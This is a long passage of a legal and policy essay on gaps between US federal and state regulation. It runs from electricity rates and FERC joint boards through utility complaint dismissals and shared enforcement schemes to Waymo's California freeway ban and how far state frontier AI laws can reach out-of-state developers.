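Panfil compares the early electricity industry with today's and describes a grid that rapidly outgrew state regulation, leaving what lawyers now call the Attleboro gap. The gap became more important as the grid expanded. Interstate sales rose from 10.7 per cent of electricity in 1928 to 17.8 per cent in 1933, according to congressional reports cited in *Regional Regulation of Public Utilities* (Jones, Burns and colleagues, 1992).

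Holding companies, which owned utilities in many states through layers of subsidiaries, were also hard for any one state to supervise. By 1932 the eight largest controlled nearly three-quarters of the investor-owned industry. One of the biggest, Middle West Utilities, operated in 39 states and went bankrupt that June.

Congress dealt with both problems in a single statute, which President Roosevelt signed on 26 August 1935. Its first part, the Public Utility Holding Company Act, let the Securities and Exchange Commission break up the holding companies into smaller systems, each serving a connected region. Many of those systems would still cross state lines, so power sold within them could fall into the Attleboro gap. The second part therefore expanded the Federal Power Act, giving the Federal Power Commission authority over the transmission and wholesale sale of electricity in interstate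 commerce. Until then, the commission had mainly licensed hydroelectric dams. Wholesale rates now had to be just and reasonable, and the commission could change those that were not.

Congress adopted the boundary the Court had drawn. According to the Senate report, the federal rate-making power covered only the wholesale transactions that Attleboro had put beyond the states. Under the House report, states kept control of local rates even when the electricity came from elsewhere, which preserved the result in the Pennsylvania case. The new law therefore did not take any rate-making power from the states, whereas preemption of state AI laws would displace rules that states already enforce.

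The Act also gave state commissions several ways to call on the federal commission. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, a state commission can complain that a utility's interstate service is inadequate. If the federal commission agrees after a hearing, it must determine what service would be adequate and order the utility to provide it, though it cannot make the utility build more generating capacity. The federal commission can also investigate the cost of generating or transmitting power in cases where it has no authority over the final price. The senators thought this would help a state set retail rates when the power station was in another state and the officials setting the rates could not easily value it.

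The Natural Gas Act of 1938 made much the same division for gas, fourteen years after Missouri and Kansas lost their cases. Cleveland, Akron and Pennsylvania's utility commission soon brought proceedings before the federal commission over the rates charged by the Hope Natural Gas Company, a West Virginia supplier. West Virginia and its commission intervened. The federal commission heard the disputes together and set the rates, which no regulator had been able to do for Missouri in 1924. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944).

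### Joint boards

The 1935 Act went further than the railway laws in offering states a share of federal power. Section 209 allows the federal commission to refer any matter under its electricity powers to a board of members from the affected states. State commissions nominate the members, and each state is entitled to the same number. A board on the Attleboro contract, for example, could have had two members from Rhode Island and two from Massachusetts, with authority that neither state had alone. According to the Senate report, the aim was to let people who knew the area decide local problems. But the federal commission chooses which matters to refer, can reject nominees, determines the legal force of the board's action, and can take the matter back.

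Section 209 also lets the federal commission confer and hold joint hearings with state commissions. The federal commission must share useful information with the states, and it can lend a state its experts as witnesses if the state pays for the experts' time and travel. The U.S. Code (2004) has a matching provision on boards and hearings for natural gas.

The federal commission hardly ever gave a board real authority. Jones and colleagues reviewed how it and its 1977 successor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), responded to requests from the states. In two cases in 1974, the federal commission refused to set up a joint board to review a multistate holding company's wholesale charges, partly because wholesale rates were a federal matter. This was a poor reason, because the purpose of section 209 was to let the commission delegate federal matters to the states.

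FERC's response to a 1983 request from Kansas was no easier to defend. Kansas wanted a joint investigation of contracts that forced gas pipelines to pay for gas whether or not they took delivery. FERC replied that the problem was not unusual enough and could be handled in pending rate cases. Between 1985 and 1992, FERC issued three sets of rules on the subject and lost repeatedly in the federal appeals court. In other cases, it called joint boards unwieldy or faulted the way a state had drafted its request.

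FERC had one good reason for caution, although it did not rely on it. State officials may use a seat on a board to push costs onto their neighbours. Jones and colleagues describe how members of the Delaware River Basin Commission, a joint federal and state body, chose a more expensive clean-up plan for political reasons over the one its experts had found superior. The same incentives would affect a board dividing the cost of a power station among several states. Yet Congress had known that state members would represent their own states, and FERC could have limited a board to planning or advice. It had already done so in the Pacific Northwest, where Congress required a joint board to help review certain power rates. FERC gave that board 90 days to comment on a judge's initial decision and made the final decision itself. Darr (1993), in *A Critical Analysis of Joint Board Policy*, also criticised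 the refusals as inconsistent with what Congress had asked for, but he had co-written the earlier study, so his assessment was not independent.

FERC's current rules still describe boards as meant for "unusual cases" and for relief when FERC cannot decide its own cases without undue delay. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cooperative Procedure with State Commissions* describes informal conferences as the method commissions use most often. Jones and colleagues checked a similar statement in an earlier edition against about 140 decisions from 1986 to 1992 that mentioned informal conferences. They found none in which FERC had used one for regional cooperation with the states. FERC had used them mostly to settle disputes or narrow the issues.

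The rules favor concurrent hearings over other joint hearings. Federal and state commissioners sit together and hear the same witnesses, but each commission keeps control of its own case. A state's presiding officer who disagrees with a ruling on evidence can make a different one for the state's record. The commissions can confer before issuing orders, but each decides separately. This saves witnesses from testifying twice and makes it harder for a company to give two regulators different accounts.

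A concurrent hearing would not have given Rhode Island a vote on the Attleboro rate, because every commission in such a hearing needs jurisdiction over the matter. On a purely wholesale rate, state commissioners can sit only as observers or advisers unless FERC refers the case to a board. A state that wants to argue for a particular result has to intervene as a party, and its commissioners can then no longer sit with those hearing the case.

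Congress ordered FERC to use boards again in 2005. FERC's order of 30 September that year, in *Docket No. AD05-13-000*, convened regional boards to study how grid operators choose which power stations to run while keeping the network within safe limits. A FERC commissioner chaired each board. According to FERC's *Joint Boards*, the western and southern boards submitted their recommendations in May and July 2006. The boards' role was to advise, so they set no rates.

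### Maryland's power station

The line between wholesale and retail prices still causes litigation. In one case, Maryland no longer relied on utilities to build their own power stations, and it wanted a new gas-fired one in the state. Local utilities bought capacity, a commitment to have generation available three years later, through a regional auction under FERC-approved rules. The auction price was too low to attract the new plant, so Maryland selected a developer, CPV Maryland, and required the utilities to sign a twenty-year contract with it.

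CPV would sell its capacity in the auction, and the contract would settle any difference between the auction price and a guaranteed price. For example, if the guaranteed price was $100 and the auction price was $70, the utilities would pay CPV $30. If the auction price was $120, CPV would pay the utilities $20 and still end up with $100.

Competing generators sued, and in April 2016 Maryland lost by eight votes to none, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing*. Maryland had guaranteed CPV a different price from the one that the federally approved auction produced. The justices held that the Federal Power Act preempted, or displaced, the state's programme because FERC had exclusive jurisdiction over interstate wholesale rates. Rhode Island had instead lost under the Constitution, before any federal body had the power to set the rate.

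Federal control of wholesale rates also limits how states set retail prices, which Congress left to them. In a 1988 case about Mississippi Power & Light, the Court held that a state deciding which costs a utility could recover from its customers could not second-guess a wholesale rate that FERC had approved. A state commission may therefore have to let a utility pass on a cost that the commission considers unreasonable.

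The Court's Maryland ruling was narrow and left open whether states could encourage new generation through tax incentives, land grants, direct subsidies or state-owned power stations. Hammond, in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing, LLC* (2016), noted that the decision was the Court's third on the federal-state boundary in about a year and gave states little guidance on which programmes would survive. At the time, Ohio, New York and Illinois were considering how to keep existing nuclear plants open. Hammond thought that states relying on wholesale markets probably could not guarantee those plants a set amount above the market price, and that general measures such as tax breaks would face political opposition.

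## What happens now when a utility or transport complaint reaches the wrong regulator?

State commissions still receive complaints about services regulated by a federal agency or by no agency. Many start informally, when a customer contacts the regulator and its staff ask the company to respond. In 2025 Utah officials contacted CenturyLink, a telephone company, three times about one customer's complaint. The Utah Public Service Commission (2026) found no record of a reply to the last two requests. After almost three months the customer filed a formal complaint. CenturyLink then asked the commission to dismiss it as a property dispute outside the commission's powers.

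A formal complaint requires the company to answer and can lead to a hearing before a judge. But the two sides cannot give a commission jurisdiction by agreeing to it, so a case can fail for lack of jurisdiction at any stage.

### A year in Pennsylvania

Robert Goeke had a Comcast business account for internet and landline service. In May 2025 he complained to Pennsylvania's utility commission that Comcast had billed him incorrectly and would not let him move his number to a mobile phone. He said he had spent at least 20 hours on calls with at least 25 people. Comcast denied overcharging him and said it had since moved the number and refunded $125.24.

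In *Robert Goeke v. Comcast Business Communications, LLC*, Administrative Law Judge John Coogan held two hearings by telephone before deciding whether the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission had jurisdiction over the dispute. He considered each service separately. A 2008 state law stops the commission from regulating internet service, and the state's definition of a public utility excludes mobile telephone companies. The landline was a harder question because it carried calls over the internet. The 2008 law also generally stops the commission from regulating the price and terms of such calls, with a few exceptions, including one for 911 emergency calls. Goeke had lost his telephone service for two days that May, but he talked about lost business. The commission might have had jurisdiction over the outage if he had complained that he could not reach 911.

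Goeke's case was also against the wrong company. Comcast Business Communications held a state certificate until September 2025, but his line had been supplied by a different Comcast company, which the commission had never regulated. Comcast's lawyer could not explain this at the second hearing. Goeke said he got different answers about which company was which, "depending on what's convenient for them".

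Comcast had filed a motion to dismiss only the day before that hearing. Coogan denied it because it lacked a required notice and came from a company that was not Goeke's provider. He then dismissed the complaint on his own initiative in April 2026. He urged Comcast to raise such points earlier, noting that its lawyers had done so at the start of similar cases in 2012 and 2015. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2026) closed the case on 8 May, a year and three days after Goeke filed it. Nobody had ruled on whether Goeke's bill was right, and Coogan did not suggest anywhere else Goeke could take the complaint.

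### What complainants learn

On 16 July 2025, a customer complained to the Missouri Public Service Commission that Brightspeed had cut off his internet service. A judge dismissed the case, *Bold Standard Co. and Jonathan Miller v. Brightspeed* (2025), the next day because internet providers are not public utilities in Missouri. The judge did not name another body he could complain to.

An Oregon customer known as G.K. had bills from early 2012 promising a $40 monthly credit until March 2020. The telephone and internet company Frontier said the message was a mistake and removed it. G.K. asked for $2,520, or $40 for each of the 63 remaining months. In *G.K. vs. Frontier Communications Northwest Inc* (2015), the Public Utility Commission of Oregon dismissed the complaint after six weeks. It explained that federal law kept states from regulating the terms of internet service, and that a federal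 appeals court had also denied the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) the power to regulate broadband as it regulates telephone companies. This resembles the Attleboro gap, since neither level of government could regulate the terms of the service.

The commission told G.K. how to request a rehearing or appeal, but neither would have helped unless the commission was wrong about its own powers. A court could probably have heard a claim for breach of contract, but the order did not mention that. The FCC later tried to bring broadband back under telephone-style regulation, and another appeals court overturned its latest attempt in January 2025, as Communications Daily reported. According to Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025), the organisations that intervened in the case decided not to take it further.

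Some dismissals are more useful because they identify the agency that has jurisdiction. The California Public Utilities Commission (1963) considered a complaint about communications lines connected to the Goldstone ground station, which exchanged radio signals with spacecraft in orbit. It found that the system's interstate uses could not be separated from its uses within California, a problem Illinois had also faced with its 23 miles of railway in the Wabash case. It concluded that the FCC had exclusive jurisdiction.

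Commissions are familiar with the federal complaint process because they use it themselves, as Louisiana's did in 1911. In 2025, the North Dakota Public Service Commission and regulators from four other states complained jointly to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) about how a regional grid operator chooses transmission projects (*North Dakota PSC Files Complaint with Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, 2025). The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission filed its own complaint in 2026 against the rules of another grid operator, PJM. Federal agencies also turn matters away. For example, Utility Dive reported that in October 2025 FERC rejected a power supplier's proposed terms for very large electricity users because they intruded on the states' control of retail rates.

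No one appears to keep a regular national count of how many complaints state commissions dismiss for lack of jurisdiction, or of how many of those complainants ever reach the right body. These orders show what can happen to a complaint, but not how often.

### Courts that wait for a regulator

A customer can also go to court, and the court may send part of the dispute to an agency. Under the doctrine of primary jurisdiction, the court waits for a regulator to answer a question within the regulator's expertise. The court still has the power to hear the case, unlike a court that dismisses a case for lack of jurisdiction.

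The doctrine comes from *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Abilene Cotton Oil*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1907. The oil company had sued in a Texas court to recover part of what it paid to ship cotton seed from Louisiana, arguing that the rate was unreasonable. The railway had charged the rate on file with the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Shippers had long been able to sue over unreasonable charges, and the Interstate Commerce Act expressly preserved existing legal remedies. The Court still held that the company had to take its objection to the ICC first. Otherwise one jury might order a refund on a rate that another jury had upheld, and two customers would pay different prices for the same journey, a form of discrimination the Act forbade.

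A court that applies the doctrine usually pauses the case, or dismisses it in a way that lets the claimant refile. It gives the claimant time to apply to the agency, as the Supreme Court explained in *Reiter v. Cooper* in 1993, but does not order the agency to take up the question.

Judges decide some claims against regulated companies without first referring them to the regulator. In 1972 Allegheny Airlines refused to let Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, board an overbooked flight. He sued for misrepresentation because the airline had not told passengers that it overbooked. An appeals court ruled that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, should consider the practice first. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1976, reasoning that judges could decide an ordinary misrepresentation claim without the board's expertise.

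Primary jurisdiction does not help a claimant if the agency lacks power over the question. If an Oregon court had paused a lawsuit by G.K. so that the state commission could consider the broadband credit, the commission would still have had to decline.

### Airlines

Congress and federal agencies have found several ways to involve states in enforcing rules the states do not control. The four below give states very different amounts of power.

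| Subject | What a state can do | Who can order a payment or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Investigate and refer | US Department of Transportation |
| Interstate movers | Enforce federal consumer rules | Federal courts, state regulators and federal agencies |
| Telephone slamming | Decide cases, if it opts in | The state commission or the FCC |
| Interstate pipelines | Inspect, if the federal agency agrees | The federal pipeline agency |

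States have the least power over airlines because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars them from enforcing their own laws on airline prices, routes and services. As Morgan Lewis' *State Attorneys General Fly into Previously Federal Airspace* (2024) explains, this left the US Department of Transportation (DOT) as the only body that could penalise airlines for unfair or deceptive practices. In 2022, 39 state and territorial attorneys general told Congress that the result was a "vacuum of oversight", according to the law blog Regulatory Oversight.

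The U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) responded in April 2024 by forming a partnership with 18 attorneys general, without transferring its power to them (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Secretary Buttigieg Launches Bipartisan Partnership with State Attorneys General*, 2024). Each state investigates the airline complaints it receives. It can refer a case to DOT if it provisionally finds that the airline broke federal rules, or if the airline ignores its questions. DOT gives these referrals priority. It also trains state staff and lets them use its complaint database (Fortune, 2024).

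A passenger stranded in Minneapolis can therefore complain to Minnesota's attorney general, whose staff can question the airline but cannot fine it. DOT has delegated mostly investigative work to the states, though Morgan Lewis described the agreement as delegating more authority to them. If DOT decides that the airline broke the law, it consults the state before choosing what to do. States have their own authority over ticket agents, so a complaint about a travel website may not need a referral.

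The U.S. Department of Transportation now lists agreements with 22 states and territories. Minnesota's was to last two years from April 2024, with optional two-year extensions, according to FOX 9's *AG Ellison, DOT announce airline passenger protection agreement*. That first term has ended, and it is unclear which states have renewed. There also seems to be no published count of the cases states have referred or of what DOT did with them, so it is hard to tell whether the fast track has sped up results for passengers.

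### Household movers

When a moving company takes a family's furniture from Ohio to Florida, federal consumer rules govern the move. Since 2005, Congress has let states enforce those rules. Under the U.S. Code, a state attorney general can sue a mover or broker in federal court on behalf of the state's residents. The state must first send the federal government a copy of its complaint. If the federal government takes no action within 60 days, the law treats it as having consented. The federal government can also join the case and appeal the result.

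The statute also removes much of the difficulty over jurisdiction to adjudicate when the defendant is in another state. DOT's agreements with the states do not address this difficulty. Under the statute, Ohio could sue in any federal district where the mover operates and serve the papers on it anywhere in the country. But the attorney general has to decide that a family's lost furniture justifies a federal lawsuit, and cannot use this law to bring a class action.

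State agencies that regulate local moves can enforce the same federal rules, and a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code lets the state keep any fine it imposes, which gives it some reason to spend money on these cases. The FMCSA (2012), the federal agency that oversees road haulage, published an updated list of the rules states may enforce, so a state agency does not have to work out where its authority ends.

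There is little evidence on results, and it is old. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the subject in *Consumer Protection* (2007), two years after the law changed. It reported that 1.6 million people a year hired interstate movers and found that the FMCSA lacked the information to judge whether its own efforts worked. In a later audit, GAO surveyed state regulators and attorneys general and recommended that DOT consider taking the programme away from the FMCSA. The auditors were evidently not satisfied that giving states the power to sue had protected consumers adequately.

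### Slamming

Slamming means switching a customer's telephone company without permission. It became common after the break-up of AT&T in the 1980s, when long-distance companies began competing for customers and some falsely told the local telephone company that a customer had agreed to switch. Congress banned the practice in 1996, and the FCC lets state commissions decide cases under its rules.

The FCC's *Implementation of the Subscriber Carrier Selection Changes Provisions of the Telecommunications Act* (2026) describes a procedure in which a state that opts in to handling complaints tells the FCC where its residents should file and how it will decide their cases. The state can withdraw with 60 days' notice. Telephone companies must direct customers to the state commission, or to the FCC if the state has not opted in. This spares customers what happened to Goeke, because the company they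 complain to has to identify the right regulator.

A company accused of slamming has up to 30 days to prove that the customer agreed. If it does not answer, the regulator presumes that the company broke the rules. A customer who has not yet paid owes nothing for the first 30 days of service. If the customer has paid, the offending company must pay the original company 150 per cent of that amount. On an $80 bill, that is $120, of which $40 goes back to the customer.

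The FCC estimates that 37 state commissions handle these complaints, out of about 52. States that opt in must report regularly on the complaints they receive, including how many were valid and which companies caused the most. No other arrangement of the four has a comparable reporting duty. At the federal level, FCC's *Protecting Consumers from Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2025) gives these figures:

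| Year | Federal slamming figures |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 8,761 complaints processed |
| 1996 | 12,795 complaints processed |
| 1997 | 20,475 complaints processed |
| 1998 | 20,154 complaints processed |
| 2003 | More than 1,500 orders issued |
| 2025 (to July) | No orders, and no complaints that described slamming |

The rules may well have discouraged dishonest companies, but the fall to zero also partly reflects the market's move to services the rules don't cover. By December 2023 about 74 per cent of home landlines ran over the internet, and the rules do not apply to them or to most mobile service. Lying to a customer to win an internet-based telephone account is therefore not slamming as the FCC defines it. The FCC denied a complaint on that ground in 2021, even though the customer alleged that telemarketers had misled them. Most of the slamming complaints it had received in recent years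 concerned switches to services outside the rules.

In July 2025 the FCC proposed replacing its detailed rules on proof of consent with a single paragraph. States would still be able to enforce the new version for services within their borders. The old rules were still in use in January 2026, when the FCC asked for permission to keep collecting the paperwork those rules require.

### Pipelines

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, oversees pipelines that cross state borders, while most states inspect those within their own borders. PHMSA can also appoint a state as its agent for interstate pipelines. State inspectors then check the pipeline and report violations, but only PHMSA can decide whether to issue a warning, an order or a fine.

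GAO's *Interstate Pipeline Inspections* (2018) describes several penalties that began with state inspectors' findings. In 2015, Connecticut inspectors found that a company had used improperly qualified welders. PHMSA fined the company $26,200, and the company replaced 14 welds. New York inspections in 2011 and 2014 led to fines of $78,900 and $61,900, mostly over corrosion control and missing safety procedures. These cases show that referrals can lead to repairs, which nobody has documented as clearly for airline passengers. GAO chose them as illustrations, so they do not show how often a state's findings lead to a penalty.

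State agents also inspected more often than PHMSA required. Washington State's agents carried out 13 extra inspections in 2015 and 2016. Federal officials told GAO that the state agents were well trained and knew the local pipelines. One regional office said it would need three or four more inspectors without the state agents.

Even so, the number of states acting as agents fell from 22 in 1973 to nine in 2018. Some left by choice. California's agency for oil and other liquid pipelines withdrew in 2013 because it was short of staff, and Texas, with more than 50,000 miles of interstate pipeline, preferred to concentrate on lines within the state. But PHMSA also turned down New Hampshire, Maryland, Nevada and Virginia, saying that it had hired more inspectors and wanted states to focus on local lines. New Hampshire's legislature had required its agency to apply every year.

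PHMSA offered temporary agreements and joint inspections instead. By April 2018 no state had asked for a joint inspection. A state would have had to pay for one itself, and several state officials thought they would be reduced to observers. GAO found that PHMSA had no plan showing how many inspectors it would need for interstate lines, so the agency had little basis for deciding that it could do without the states, though it may have been right that local pipelines posed the greater risk. As with FERC's joint boards, a state can share the work only when the federal agency wants it to.

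### Waymo's freeway ban

Federal law governs driverless taxis as vehicles, including their safety standards and recalls, while states govern how they operate on their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permit to drive, but Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, also needed the state utility commission's approval before it could carry passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). A passenger whose taxi drives into roadworks might have reason to complain to either state agency or to the federal vehicle safety regulator.

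Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Freeway rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

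On 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It did not need to sue or collect a fine, because Waymo could not lawfully operate there without the permit. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The federal recall had covered the same kind of fault but had not kept the cars out of construction zones, so the state's separate power over their operation made a practical difference.

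Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the California DMV's authority ends at the state line (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance. It probably also saw that it would struggle to explain to Arizona why cars that California considered dangerous were safe in Phoenix. California had unusual leverage because Waymo is based there and runs more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*).

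Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company would not say how long its wider pause on freeway rides would last. Waymo needs the California DMV's agreement before its driverless cars can return to freeways in that state. The DMV has no such authority in Arizona, Florida or Texas, so Waymo could resume freeway rides there before satisfying California, unless regulators with authority there intervened.

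## How far can a US state reach an AI developer based elsewhere?

California could keep Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways because they need a state permit and have to be on the road to earn money. A language model can earn money in a state without being physically there, since its developer can train it in one state, run it on servers in a second and sell it to customers in all fifty. State laws on the most capable models rely mainly on duties to publish and report, backed by fines. If a developer based elsewhere ignores these duties, the state's attorney general has to show that the statute covers the company, that the Constitution allows the state to regulate it, and that a court has power over it.

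### Who the frontier laws cover

Three states have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as close to California's law, with a few important differences. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

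California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In all three states, the heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. The attorney general enforces the law in each state.

| Law | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
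| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

These sums are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that just reaches the $500 million threshold, and much less for the largest developers.

The laws differ in the link they require between the model and the state. New York's covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It would therefore cover a California company that offers its frontier model to New Yorkers. A company that only licenses someone else's model, or builds an application on it, would not be a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance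 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

SB 53 has no equivalent wording. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's wording could help the state's law survive a constitutional challenge. California has less need of this protection because it is the home regulator for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all have their headquarters there, while New York and Illinois are mostly host regulators. But if California sued a developer in Texas whose model no Californian could use, a judge would have to decide whether SB 53 applied.

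Courts in California and Illinois already apply a presumption against extraterritoriality to their own states' statutes. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's consumer fraud law applied only if the relevant events took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. If a court applied that test to SB 315, much would depend on which events it considered relevant, because a developer's safety work probably happens in San Francisco while the people using the model may be in Chicago.

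A developer could also avoid New York's law by training elsewhere and refusing to serve New Yorkers, though few would want to give up that market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) predicts that developers will operate in all three states and calls the laws a de facto national standard. That standard results from where the customers are and does not settle what the Constitution allows.

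### From takeover bids to pork

The Supreme Court used the dormant commerce clause to stop Illinois from regulating interstate rail rates in *Wabash* and Rhode Island from setting the price of electricity sold into Massachusetts in *Attleboro*. Under the same doctrine, courts today nearly always strike down state laws that openly favour local businesses. The frontier AI laws treat local and outside developers alike, so a challenger has to argue that they control conduct in other states or burden interstate trade too heavily.

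The argument about control draws on *Edgar v. MITE* (1982). Illinois required a bidder for any company with certain ties to the state to register the offer with a state official, who could block it. MITE, a Delaware corporation based in Connecticut, wanted to buy Chicago Rivet & Machine. About 27 per cent of the target's shareholders lived in Illinois, but blocking the offer would also have stopped shareholders in other states from selling to MITE. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down because its burdens were too great. Justice White also thought the law invalid because it directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois, but he did not win a majority for that reasoning.

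The Supreme Court went further in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), holding that a state may not control commerce wholly outside its borders. It said judges should look at a law's practical effect and at what would happen if other states passed similar laws. Connecticut had required out-of-state brewers to declare that they charged its wholesalers no more than they charged in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island. A brewer that had posted its Connecticut price could not then offer a lower one in Massachusetts without risking a violation. For years afterwards, companies cited *Healy* against almost any state law that changed how they operated elsewhere.

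The argument about burden comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which held that a law that treats everyone alike is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits. An Arizona official had ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its melons in Arizona so that the crates would show where they came from. The grower had been packing them 31 miles away in Blythe, California, and would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. The justices ruled that Arizona's interest in the reputation of its melons could not justify that cost.

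In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court made challenges of both kinds harder. California bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept without enough room to lie down, stand up or turn around, and from those pigs' offspring. Californians eat about 13 per cent of the country's pork but import nearly all of it, so most of the farmers who would have to rebuild their pens live in other states. The producers estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by 9.2 per cent.

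All nine justices rejected the producers' claim that a state law is almost always invalid if it has the practical effect of controlling conduct elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that many ordinary state laws have that effect, including those on taxes, pollution and libel. He read *Healy* as a case about protectionism, because Connecticut had tried to give its own beer buyers an advantage at other states' expense.

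The producers also lost the *Pike* claim, but only by five votes to four, and the five did not all agree on the reasons. Three of them thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Two of those three and the other two justices in the majority thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. The four dissenters would have let the claim go ahead. Six justices still accepted that courts can weigh burdens against benefits in cases like this, so challengers can still bring *Pike* claims.

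Gorsuch also preserved part of *Edgar*. In his first footnote, he said the Illinois takeover law "directly regulated out-of-state transactions by those with no connection to the State". He linked the objection to such laws to the Constitution's "horizontal separation of powers", meaning the limits states must respect because they are equals. He did not define those limits, and opponents of state AI laws now rely heavily on the footnote.

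### Regulating the training or the sale

If New York ordered every developer in the country to pause large training runs at set points and test the model for dangerous abilities, the order would cover a California company with no customers in New York. New York would then be directly regulating conduct in California by a company with no connection to New York, which is close to what the footnote describes. The rule would also do badly under *Healy*'s question about other states. If California required the tests at different points, the developer might have to pause at both states' points, and if California banned the tests as too dangerous, the developer could not obey both states.

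New York's best defence would be to point to the harm within the state. A model trained in California might help someone attack a New York hospital even if nobody in New York had ever paid for the model. Preventing such an attack would count as a local benefit under *Pike*, and the argument resembles the effects doctrine in international law. But the Court hasn't said whether a risk of this kind gives a company a connection to the state. I expect most judges would want something more definite, such as customers there.

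Suppose New York instead banned the developer from selling New Yorkers access to the model unless it had tested the model during training. The developer would have to do the same work in California, but *Ross* would strongly favour New York, since California's pork law also used a ban on local sales to change how people worked elsewhere. The developer would have a connection to New York because it had chosen to sell there. The rule would not tie New York's prices to those of other states, so *Healy* would not help the developer much.

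A developer's best hope would be *Pike*. It is unlikely to train a separate model for New York, whereas a farmer can at least try to keep some pigs in larger pens for California, so one state's testing rule could determine what everyone in the country receives. But the pork producers also argued that they could not separate the Californian part of their supply chain, and they lost. A developer would need better evidence, such as the cost of the tests and the delay they caused.

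A rule about the service itself is safer still. For example, a New York rule requiring chatbots to tell users in the state that they are talking to a machine would easily pass all three tests, and a developer could show the notice only in New York.

Illinois's audit requirement is harder to classify. An auditor of a San Francisco company would mostly examine work done in San Francisco, which gives the company grounds to object. But the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements and does not prescribe how to train a model. Illinois can defend the audit as a condition of serving people in Illinois, much as California defended its pork law. The requirement would probably survive on that basis, unless a developer could show that the burden of complying far outweighed the audit's benefit to Illinois.

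### xAI's case against Colorado

No court has yet ruled on these questions for an AI law. The closest any has come was in a lawsuit over Colorado's SB 24-205, which required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 9 April, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court in the state to block the law (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The company faced penalties of $20,000 per violation.

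Two of xAI's six claims concerned interstate commerce. The law applied to developers "doing business" in Colorado and protected any "consumer", defined as a Colorado resident, even if that resident was outside the state at the time. xAI gave the example of a healthcare company that has no offices in Colorado and uses Grok to help make medical decisions. If a Colorado resident visited one of the company's clinics in another state, xAI said, it could be liable in Colorado for the company's decision about that patient. xAI argued that this was the direct regulation of out-of-state transactions that the *Ross* footnote ruled out.

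xAI had some support from earlier cases. In *Styczinski v. Arnold* (2022), a federal appeals court objected to a Minnesota law on bullion dealers because it covered a sale to a Minnesota resident anywhere in the world. The Tenth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Colorado, had said in 1999 that the internet needs a cohesive national scheme of regulation. Both decisions came before *Ross*, though, and the second is difficult to reconcile with it if it means that states cannot regulate online services one by one.

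xAI's own facts also weakened its argument. To show that the law covered it, the company said it did business in Colorado and had business customers and many registered Grok users there, so it was not a company with "no connection to the State". xAI also cited *Watson v. Employers Liability* (1954) for the limits on state power, but the state won that case. The Supreme Court let Louisiana apply its law to an insurance contract made elsewhere because the injury had happened in Louisiana.

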